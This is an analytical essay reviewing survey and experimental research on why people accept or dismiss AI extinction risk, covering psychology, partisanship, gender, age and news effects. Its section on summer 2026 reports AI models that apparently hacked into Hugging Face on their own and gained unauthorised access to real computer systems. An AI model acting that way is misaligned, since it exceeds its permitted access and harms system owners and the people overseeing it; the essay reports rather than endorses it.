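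The cause of a low score is also unclear. Any of the four barriers could explain why messages about extinction did badly, but people may simply have considered extinction unlikely and preferred to sign a petition about something likelier. Others may have thought that a petition could save jobs but not the species. Only three messages covered the theme, so some of the weakness could also be in the writing.

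Some of the results count against death avoidance. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet that theme did better than existential risk. When people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A theme that strongly reminds people of death can evidently still move them. The success of jobs and children fits the self-reference explanation better, but people also think job losses are much more likely than extinction, and this test can't separate the effect of self-reference from that of perceived likelihood. A better test would change one feature at a time. For example, it could compare extinction caused by AI with extinction caused by a pandemic, which would keep the deaths but remove the association with robots.

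Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at the campaign agency Blue State and at a think tank. Their test is well designed for choosing a campaign message, but they say little about the possibility that people who don't respond have considered the claim and disagreed.

### Explanations of alarm

Sceptics also have psychological explanations for why others are worried, and often cite the same influences that others use to explain dismissal. They say that films have led people to imagine murderous robots. They also argue that worried people attribute human motives to machines, and that only an animal shaped by evolution would want to dominate anyone. A third suggestion is status anxiety, in which people whose standing depends on being clever feel threatened by something cleverer and mistake a threat to their position for a threat to the species.

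PauseAI reverses two of these explanations. It argues that attributing human qualities to machines makes people too calm, because they expect a very intelligent AI to be wise and kind as well, and that pride in human intelligence makes people refuse to believe a machine could surpass it. Both sides may be partly right, since one person can imagine a friendly machine and another a hostile one. But we can't predict whether someone will be calm or alarmed just because they picture AI as a person.

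There is some research related to the charge that alarm comes from a taste for conspiracy. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, ran four studies with 1,897 people. In the first, 300 Americans rated their agreement with ten statements about AI plots on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the statements described plots by people, such as government officials, and half described plots by AI itself, such as "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". The average rating was 3.17, so on balance people disagreed.

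People agreed more if they thought AI could operate without human help, and less if they thought its interests matched people's. How intelligent they thought AI was made no significant difference.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these perceptions cause the beliefs. They had 400 people read about ShopWise, an invented shopping assistant that either acted alone or needed users' instructions, and that served either its users or the app's developers. Average agreement with statements about plots was 3.74 when ShopWise acted alone and 2.83 when it needed instructions. It was 3.61 when ShopWise served the developers and 2.97 when it served its users. The differences were about half a point in a study of an invented banking chatbot and about 0.7 in a repeat of the shopping study in the United States and China.

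Worry about AI risk is not itself a conspiracy belief. Zhao and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as the assumption that malicious groups secretly plotted an important event or development. The standard argument for loss of control, as in Bostrom's example of the mathematical problem, doesn't depend on secrecy, a plot or malice. Most people who fear loss of control have published their reasons at length, and the companies that worry them openly advertise what they are building.

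The scale blurs that line, though. A person who expects AI to escape human control might well agree that it will try to control humanity, and the scale would count that as a conspiracy belief. Another statement claims that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, which some respondents may have agreed with because of news reports. In the first study, belief in plots had a correlation of 0.63 with feeling that AI threatens society, but some of that comes from overlap between the questions. The experiments show that people become more suspicious of a system when they learn that it acts by itself for somebody else's benefit, which is a sensible reaction. They don't show that alarm comes from a conspiratorial personality.

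Conspiracy beliefs can also lead people to dismiss AI risk. Some reject warnings about extinction because they think technology companies invented the danger to advertise their products. PauseAI replies that many of the people giving these warnings are scientists with nothing to gain.

### Personality, anxiety and reasoning style

If temperament explains who fears extinction from AI, then anxious people, or people who reason in a certain way, should consider it more likely. Much of the seemingly relevant research measures something else. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia and reported that 96 percent had a fear of death connected with AI. They took a standard questionnaire about existential anxiety and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement.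 One statement was that the respondent often thinks about death and feels anxious about it.

The prefix probably had little effect on people's answers. Of the 300 people, 143 had not heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT, yet 271 agreed with the statement about death. So at least 114 people reported anxiety in connection with developments they hadn't heard of. Presumably they were just anxious about death, or tended to agree with survey statements. Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited through social media and had no comparison group that answered without the prefix. They also didn't ask whether AI would cause human extinction, so their survey can't link anxiety to that belief.

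People's general attitudes to AI don't show how seriously they take its risks. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier research on how a readiness to see conspiracies relates to attitudes towards AI, but someone can dislike AI for its dull prose and still find the idea of AI causing human extinction absurd. Conversely, Meikle used ChatGPT almost every day in 2024 and thought that an AI would need to be only slightly cleverer than people to threaten their existence.

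The closest thing to evidence that reasoning style affects estimates of extinction risk comes from the adversarial collaboration, where most of the sceptics were superforecasters. But the sceptics and the concerned group differed in profession and in how they had joined the project, so reasoning style may not explain their disagreement. A proper study would first measure participants' anxiety, personality and reasoning style, then some months later ask them for the odds of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. If anxious people gave higher odds for all four, they would be pessimistic in general, which wouldn't explain why people disagree about AI in particular.

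### The symmetry problem

PauseAI advises its supporters not to get angry with critics who call the AI safety movement a cult, because such accusations can come from fear and denial. This treats the criticism as a symptom of emotion instead of an argument to be answered. A sceptic can use terror management theory to explain PauseAI just as easily as its critics. According to the theory, people ease their fear of death by joining something larger than themselves that will outlast them, and a movement to save humanity would meet that need.

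*5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* invents a character for each reason, such as a manager whose career depends on AI and a scientist who has denied his anxieties since childhood. The post acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissal. A sceptic could write five equally believable stories about people who are alarmed. *Motivated reasoning confirmation bias and AI risk theory* applies psychological explanations more evenly to both sides. It argues that intelligent people who care about the truth keep believing conflicting things largely because they favour evidence for what they already believe or want to be true. This bias may explain why the disagreement lasts, but it doesn't explain how the disagreement began.

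People's accounts of their own minds deserve more weight than an opponent's diagnosis. Bengio, who started worrying late, said of his earlier failure to take the danger seriously, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". He said it was hard on the ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. He was better placed to know his reasons than anyone else, although people who have changed their minds may be too ready to see their old view as a weakness.

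Testing a psychological explanation requires predictions that differ from those of honest disagreement, in which people weigh the evidence and reach different conclusions. If the disagreement is honest, an influence unrelated to the evidence should not change people's estimates.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What should happen if people honestly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Death avoidance | Writing about one's own death lowers the estimated odds of extinction from AI and from nuclear war | Neither estimate changes |
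| Misjudged growth | Seeing a trend worked out year by year raises forecasts, mostly among people who do badly at growth puzzles | People who solve the puzzles still disagree as much as everyone else |
| No personal link | Setting the same disaster in the reader's own town makes it seem likelier | It may be more upsetting, but no likelier |
| Fiction as a cause of calm | Describing the danger in the language of films lowers estimates | The language makes no difference |
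| Fiction as a cause of alarm | The same description raises estimates | The language makes no difference |
| Human motives as a cause of alarm | People who see intentions in cars and storms give higher odds, whatever they know about AI | Seeing intentions elsewhere is unrelated to the odds |
| Taste for conspiracy | People who believe in unrelated plots give higher odds | Believing in other plots is unrelated to the odds |

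The two predictions about fiction contradict each other, so an experiment could refute at least one. The tests in the last two rows would be weaker than the others because researchers can't randomly assign personality, and people who believe in conspiracies may differ from others in education or where they get their news.

If the disagreement is honest, people should also change their estimates when they learn something relevant. Several concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration did so. The sceptics hardly changed theirs, but denial is an unlikely explanation, because people who can't bear to think about extinction would presumably not have signed up to spend weeks arguing about it.

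The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. Suppose writing about death lowered people's average estimate of AI risk from 15 percent to 14 percent. Death avoidance would then make people calmer, but it would explain very little of the gap between the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent.

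## Trust, politics, gender and age

Hardly anyone can check whether an AI system might escape human control, so most people rely on somebody else's judgement. According to the social account of disagreement about AI risk, people choose whose judgement to accept partly based on whom they trust and what their group thinks. Recent American polls give this account some support. Liberals are now much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity, although the two groups hardly differed in 2023. But politics, gender, age, education and income together explain little of why one person worries about AI more than another.

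### Cultural cognition

The best-developed version of this account is cultural cognition theory. The Cultural Cognition Project, a group of scholars, defines cultural cognition as people's tendency to fit their beliefs about disputed facts, such as whether global warming is a serious threat, to the values that define their cultural identity. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the law professor Dan Kahan traces the idea to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that disputes about danger are fundamentally disputes about the ideal society.

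The theory starts from values, which Kahan measures on two scales by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes "The women's rights movement has gone too far". The other, which includes "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", runs from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members even if that limits their choices.

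People who accept that an activity is dangerous will probably want to restrict it and will blame whoever does it. They therefore have a motive to doubt the dangers of activities they value and to believe in the dangers of those they resent. Pollution is the standard example. Individualists like commerce and don't want it restricted, and hierarchists hear a warning about pollution as an attack on the competence of the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians already see industry as a source of injustice, so they readily believe that it does harm.

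The theory could support opposite predictions about who will worry about AI. It seems to predict that people who admire business and distrust government will doubt talk of catastrophe, while egalitarians who resent powerful companies will find it credible. But Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is a cowboy who is unconcerned about global warming and worries about anything that threatens the social order. Such a person might well be alarmed by a machine that obeys nobody. Kahan also accepts that a society's history determines which dangers its members fight over. The theory therefore predicts that people with opposing values will divide over some risks, but not whether AI will be one of them or which side will be more afraid, so it is hard to refute.

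The closest test on AI is a May 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023). The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's, along with general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology. All four helped to predict attitudes to AI, and including them in a statistical model improved its fit to the answers.

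This supports the idea that values matter, but the evidence has limits. One of the statements used to measure scepticism, "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", is close to the attitude the study was trying to explain. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assumed that values shape attitudes to AI rather than the reverse, and they asked about uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, not about extinction.

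Rafe and colleagues draw on the same tradition to explain why the Americans most worried about AI also worry most about dangerous driving. That finding fits the theory less well than it seems to, because Kahan's cowboy worries about some dangers and dismisses others, depending on whom those dangers discredit. Worrying about everything looks more like a sign of general anxiety than of membership in a cultural group.

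### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a political divide that has opened since 2023. That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that by June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Republicans had previously been the more concerned party since 2021.

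| Survey | What people said | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | The same | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned about "a technology" ending humanity | 46% | 37% |
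| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The rows don't form a single trend, because some compare parties and others compare ideologies, and many Democrats don't call themselves liberal. Still, they show that people on the left were no more worried than people on the right in 2023 but clearly more worried by September 2026.

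Other studies found no political divide as late as the autumn of 2025. *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.) reports a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from scams to superintelligence. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and bias, as cultural cognition theory predicts, but politics made no notable difference to the other 14 concerns or to the overall level of worry. A national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue.

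These results conflict with YouGov's less than they appear to. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, YouGov's figures of 61 and 44 percent would amount to a correlation of only 0.17 between ideology and concern, and adding moderates would probably lower it. Travis M. treated correlations below 0.15 as negligible, so a gap as large as YouGov's could easily have counted as negligible in a study of that kind. The divide may also be new. Travis M. wrote that concern about AI had not become political "yet", and PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes researchers who expect it to.

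### Why only liberals moved

A rise of 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If each poll included about 300 liberals, chance alone would seldom change the figure by more than 8 points.

Changes in who calls themselves liberal can't explain much of the rise either. Of every 100 liberals in 2023, 42 were concerned and 58 were not. For the concerned share to reach 61 percent only because people dropped the label, 31 of those 58 would have had to drop it, and none of the 42. If newcomers alone caused the rise, the number of liberals would have had to grow by almost half, with every newcomer concerned. Some people have surely changed labels since 2023, but not in such numbers or so strictly according to whether they were concerned.

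Experience with AI doesn't easily explain the political differences in worry about it. In YouGov (2026), 18 percent of very liberal Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 28 percent of the very conservative. In 2023, frequent users worried more about extinction, so on that evidence conservatives should now be more worried than liberals.

Party leaders are a more likely explanation for the partisan gap. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the Trump administration as inclined to favour the technology industry and faster development. The president's enthusiasm for AI may worry liberals who distrust him and reassure conservatives. Trust in regulators also differs by party. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 36 percent of Democrats. Democrats had more trust in the European Union, at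 about 54 percent, against 33 percent of Republicans. People who think nobody competent is overseeing a technology have a sensible reason to consider it more dangerous.

The timing only partly fits the idea that people follow their party's leaders. Among Democrats, concern about AI in general had already risen from 31 to 46 percent between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. Republicans also grew more concerned in those years, so the early rise probably had causes that affected both parties. The 9-point fall among Republicans between 2023 and 2025 fits that idea better, but conservatives' worry about extinction barely changed.

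Distrust of AI companies could also have made liberals more worried, especially egalitarian ones who dislike concentrated wealth, but it can't by itself explain why only liberals became more worried, because most conservatives probably share it. In September 2026, 74 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If liberals make up 30 percent of adults, then even if all of them distrust these leaders, about 63 percent of other adults must distrust them too.

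Cues from party leaders therefore explain the divide best, though the evidence is circumstantial. If this explanation is right and a Democratic president promoted AI as keenly, liberals should grow calmer and conservatives more worried, even if the technology and the warnings stayed the same. Researchers could test this now by showing people the same statement about AI risk and randomly attributing it to a Democratic or a Republican leader.

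### What distrust does to a warning

Distrust of AI companies can raise or lower people's worry about AI risk. Suppose the head of an AI company says on television that AI could wipe out humanity and that his company is building it carefully. A viewer who distrusts him may decide that the company is reckless and its promises are worthless, and become more worried. Another viewer who distrusts him just as much may decide that he is exaggerating his product's power to impress investors, and become less worried.

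Quinnipiac's figures limit how common the second reaction can be. In its poll, 74 percent of people distrusted AI leaders, and most of those had no trust in them at all. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival. At least 47 percent of the public must therefore have been in both groups, which is nearly two thirds of the people who distrusted AI leaders. Distrust evidently doesn't make most people dismiss the danger. The published totals can't show whether it makes them worry more, because people who trusted the leaders might have been just as concerned.

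A survey of 1,330 US adults in May 2024 gives better evidence that distrust goes with worry. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured concern about eight possible outcomes, including faked election material, scams, job loss and conscious robots. They also asked people how far they agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate while planning for side effects. Both measures used seven-point scales, and each additional point of agreement went with 0.17 points less concern, a difference of about one point between people who strongly disagreed and people who strongly agreed. Worry may also cause some of the distrust, since people who fear AI for other reasons are unlikely to want its makers to innovate freely.

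Trust in scientists is more complicated because scientists both build AI and warn about it. Palm and colleagues found less concern among people who thought science can overcome almost any problem, but that question measures optimism about science rather than trust in what scientists say. Someone who trusts what scientists say should become more worried on hearing Hinton or Bengio. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so the same warning could affect them differently even if both understood it equally well.

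In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists or other people in general were more likely to trust AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences and for people's hopes and fears about AI. The researchers suggest that people who can't judge how a system works rely on their trust in whoever develops or regulates it. However, someone could easily trust a chatbot's answers without believing that humanity will survive more advanced AI, or the reverse.

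### AI as one more grievance

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that many people see AI as one more social and economic pressure that makes life feel harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. In their view, people who are doing well see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people who feel that the system has failed them expect AI to make things worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that two patterns are connected. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects. Separate research found that poorer people trust institutions less and more often feel a sense of grievance. Because these findings come from different surveys, they don't establish that the people with grievances are the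 same people who worry about AI.

American data on income give little support to the grievance hypothesis. Travis M. found that neither household income nor social class predicted concern. Palm and colleagues found slightly more concern among people with higher incomes after controlling for other differences. But those controls included attitudes to Silicon Valley and to science, so they may have removed the resentment through which low income is supposed to raise concern. This objection doesn't apply to Travis M.'s analysis, which didn't include trust in institutions.

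The hypothesis does fit the finding that people worry more about society than about themselves. In Travis M.'s survey, 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 46 percent expected AI's effects on society to be negative, but only 28 percent expected that for their own lives. Someone can have a comfortable job and still think the country is going wrong. If that feeling drives worry about AI, researchers should ask about grievance directly instead of using income as a stand-in.

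### Women and men

Women worry somewhat more about AI than men do. Palm and colleagues found that women scored 0.27 points higher on the seven-point concern scale, even after controlling for use of AI, education, income, race, religiosity, party and attitudes to science and innovation. Gender was the only demographic trait consistently related to all four of their measures, which also covered support for developing AI and views of its risks and benefits. Travis M. found a small difference in the same direction.

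The difference between men and women is modest, about a quarter of the gap between people at opposite ends of the scale on the Silicon Valley question. Someone's view of the technology industry therefore predicts their level of concern much better than their sex does.

Worry also seems to put women off using AI more than men. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed two British surveys from 2023 and 2024 with 9,172 respondents in all. It found that 20.9 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment, and exceeded 45 percentage points among some young, digitally fluent people with strong concerns about society.

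This complicates the usual practice of controlling for AI use. If worry keeps some women from using AI, then comparing women and men with the same level of use removes part of the difference that researchers want to measure, so the 0.27 points may be too low. But using AI may also make people less worried, in which case controlling for use is right. Surveys taken at a single moment can't separate these two effects.

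Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's caution may be a reasonable response to unsolved problems with privacy, bias and misinformation, and they object to treating it as a lack of confidence or skill. Their results can't show whether women judge those problems more accurately than men, but the results also give no reason to treat men's lower level of concern as the correct one.

None of these studies measured how likely women and men think extinction is. A woman who worries more than her husband about scams and her children's schooling might still give the same odds of extinction as he does.

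### The young catch up with the old

In 2021, older Americans were clearly more uneasy about AI than young ones. Five years later, the difference had nearly disappeared, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The table shows the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
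|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups grew from 12 points to 19 and then shrank to 4. A permanent feature of old age, such as unease with new gadgets, can't easily explain these changes. Most people under 30 use chatbots, so their growing concern doesn't come from unfamiliarity either.

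Expecting job losses can't be the only thing that determines how people feel about AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it also rose, from 69 to 72 percent, but the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56 to 47 percent.

Young people lean left, so some of the rise in concern among liberals may reflect a rise among the young. Combining the Pew and YouGov trends can't show whether this is true, because Pew asked about AI in general and YouGov asked about extinction. YouGov could find out by comparing young conservatives with older liberals in its own polls.

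### Jobs, privacy and the end of humanity

People who worry about AI's effect on privacy or employment don't necessarily worry about extinction. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83 percent about personal privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance. Only 41 percent were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Large majorities of both parties are concerned about misinformation and privacy, so those issues don't divide Americans politically as extinction has begun to.

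Workers' concern about their own jobs has hardly changed. According to YouGov, 35 percent of American workers were concerned in July 2023 that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours, and the figure was the same two years later. It was 36 percent in spring 2026, when 64 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs. Liberals' concern about extinction rose by 19 points over roughly the same period. Job insecurity is therefore unlikely to have caused that rise, unless liberal workers became more worried about their jobs while conservative workers became less worried by about the same amount.

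### How much these differences explain

Travis M. tried to predict people's overall concern from twelve traits, including age, gender, education, income, class, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of political leaning. Together they explained 8 percent of the variation. Predictions using all twelve would have errors only about 4 percent smaller than assuming everyone had the average level of concern. Even these figures overstate how well the traits predict concern, because twelve traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3 percent of the variation by chance in a sample of 403.

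The ideological gap in YouGov's September 2026 poll is similar in size. A correlation of 0.17 means that ideology explains about 3 percent of the variation in who is concerned about extinction. Nearly four in ten liberals were not concerned, while more than four in ten conservatives were concerned. A 17-point gap can matter a great deal in an election or a vote in Congress, but a person's ideology is a weak guide to whether that person is concerned.

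Attitudes such as trust and caution predict concern better than demographic traits do. Palm and colleagues found that people who most strongly agreed that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI scored 1.3 points higher on the concern scale than those who most strongly disagreed. But these attitudes are closely related to concern itself, so the finding leaves open why some people are more cautious than others.

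### Other countries

The demographic differences appear well beyond the United States, at least for concern about AI in general. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that across 25 countries, older adults, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. In the median country, 34 percent of people were more concerned, compared with roughly half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Education may affect concern indirectly, since Palm and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to Americans' concern once they controlled for AI use and attitudes to science.

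Pickering and colleagues found that Japanese respondents who expected AI to replace their job trusted AI more, while in Britain this expectation was unrelated to trust. Fear of AI also reduced trust more in Britain than in Japan.

Politics is the hardest of these factors to generalise about. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They found that support for legal limits on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate. But they did not model any influence of views of AI on politics, so they could not have detected people who chose a party partly because of its technology policy. Supporting a law is also different from fearing extinction. Kahan developed his scales on Americans and suspects that they would work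 poorly in translation, because a Swede or a Brazilian may interpret a statement about welfare cheats differently. If AI's political associations depend on who governs a country and which companies its people resent, left-wing voters in other countries may be no more worried than right-wing ones, or even less worried.

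## How warnings and real incidents change minds

News can make people take AI risk more seriously by reporting warnings from people in a position to know, or incidents that resemble what they warn about. Americans saw plenty of both in the summer of 2026. Focus groups suggest that an account of a real incident can persuade people who dismiss executives' warnings. But the groups were small, and repeated national polls give mixed evidence on how much the news changed opinion.

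### What testimony and example should do

Testimony should be most persuasive to people who trust the speaker. It should also persuade more when the speaker loses something by speaking, such as a job, and less when the speaker has said the same thing before. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, so anyone who heard him repeat the warning in 2026 learned little from it.

An example can persuade even people who trust nobody in the industry. One reason is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. After a plane crash leads the news for a week, flying seems more dangerous, although one crash hardly changes the odds. If this heuristic drives opinion about AI, worry should rise with vivid coverage of an incident and fall as people forget it.

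An incident is also evidence, so it should change a careful person's estimate of the risk. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 30 percent chance that today's AI systems are prone to breaking out of the limits people set for them. She thinks a serious public case within a year has a 50 percent chance of happening if they are, and a 5 percent chance if they aren't. When she reads about such a case, her 30 percent should rise to 0.30 × 0.50 ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05), or 81 percent. If she thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 3 percent if the systems are prone to this and 0.5 percent if they aren't, her overall estimate should rise from 1.25 to about 2.5 percent. A second, unrelated incident would raise it only to 2.9 percent, because she would already be fairly confident that the systems are prone to this.

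Elena has doubled her estimate but still thinks extinction is very unlikely. Her new estimate should also last after the news coverage ends, whereas worry based on how easily examples come to mind should fade with the coverage.

### July to September 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI said that its AI had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) presented the incident as the kind of science fiction that AI companies had warned would become real. For readers who saw it that way, the incident made the earlier warnings more credible. But most people who know about the break-in know because OpenAI disclosed it, so their belief that it happened also depends on testimony.

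About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Senator Bernie Sanders then made the simplest version of the argument from testimony, saying that the people building the technology themselves admit it could threaten humanity's future.

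Americans also heard reassurance from the president. When asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, President Trump said he wasn't, and that his concern was losing the AI race, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Someone who trusts him more than Anthropic's researchers could have followed the news closely all month and ended up less worried.

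### An account that worked on conservatives

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, made the most direct comparison of the two routes. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

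The first script presented warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes this argument as fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Musk had worked for President Trump in 2025, so conservatives probably did not reject the warnings only because they came from political opponents.

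For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect on both liberals and conservatives. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

The availability heuristic alone doesn't explain this well. Participants in the second round mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films, but people in July could presumably have pictured the same scenes, and those images hadn't been enough to make the danger believable. The news that a machine had really done something similar seems to have mattered more, as we would expect if people were learning from evidence.

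But other parts of the script also changed between the rounds. The August version admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made people less likely to dismiss it as silly. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more persuasive. The script also dropped the executives when it added the incident, so the groups can't show whether the two would have worked better together.

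Engagious also didn't assign people to the scripts at random. It gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't check its use of "sizable". The firm sells advice on messages, which gives it a reason to find one that works, and it tested this one for use in support of safety rules. People's reactions during the session also don't show what they believed a month later. The results are a good reason to run a proper experiment, but they are weak evidence for any precise claim.

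Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session. If the same was true of the public, millions of Americans had not heard of it either, so it could not have changed their minds about AI risk.

### One number rose and another stood still

Several of the most widely quoted polls from that autumn can't show a rise in concern because they have no earlier reading for comparison. The SmarterArticles essay says that belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September, but its evidence is the Politico poll, which is one of these. Two others are the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which found on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and the poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

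The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly measured the share of Americans who name AI among three possible causes of extinction. The share had reached 24 percent in December 2025 and was 34 percent by the middle of August 2026, after the break-in but before Coxon resigned. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" may have caused the increase.

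The rise is probably real, because with about 300 people in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points. Its speed is less certain, since the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. Ten points in roughly eight months is 1.25 points a month, the same pace as in the months after ChatGPT's release and nearly three times the pace between April 2024 and December 2025. A 3-point rise would be no faster than the pace in that later period. The Observatory also ran no survey between December and the summer, so some of the increase may have come before any break-in by an agent.

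What the series measures is also debatable. Readers commenting on the December results objected that someone may know about the danger and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that this should matter little, because hardly anybody has three other extinction risks seriously in mind. That seems wrong, at least for Britain, given how many people there named climate change, nuclear weapons and a pandemic in Rethink Priorities' survey. The number therefore depends partly on how readily AI comes to mind compared with other risks, and a summer of stories about rogue agents would change that. The Observatory adds that its participants' estimates of the probability of extinction have usually followed a similar trend.

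The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked a different question three times.

| In your day-to-day life, will AI do... | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Almost all the change in opinion came before the summer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to harm education rose from 54 to 64 percent. The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the summer's news is unlikely to have raised the share expecting more harm than good by more than 3 points.

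### How both can be true

Whether AI could end humanity and how it affects daily life are separate questions. A man who reads that AI agents broke into a technology company may add AI to the things he thinks could end humanity. But he has learned nothing about the program that helps him write to his landlord, so he has no reason to change his answer about daily life.

The share of people who name AI as a cause of extinction could also rise without much change in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people began naming AI over the summer and were otherwise typical. Five or six of them would already have expected more harm than good in March, leaving four or five who could switch. If half of those did, the national share expecting more harm would rise by about 2 points, which polls of this size can't reliably detect.

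The periods also differ, since the Observatory's 10-point rise covers December to August and Quinnipiac's comparison starts in March. If most of the growth in awareness came in the winter, when opinion about daily life was also getting worse, the two series may not conflict. In addition, the Observatory's respondents take online surveys for pay, and they may well hear about AI incidents sooner than the average person who answers Quinnipiac's telephone calls.

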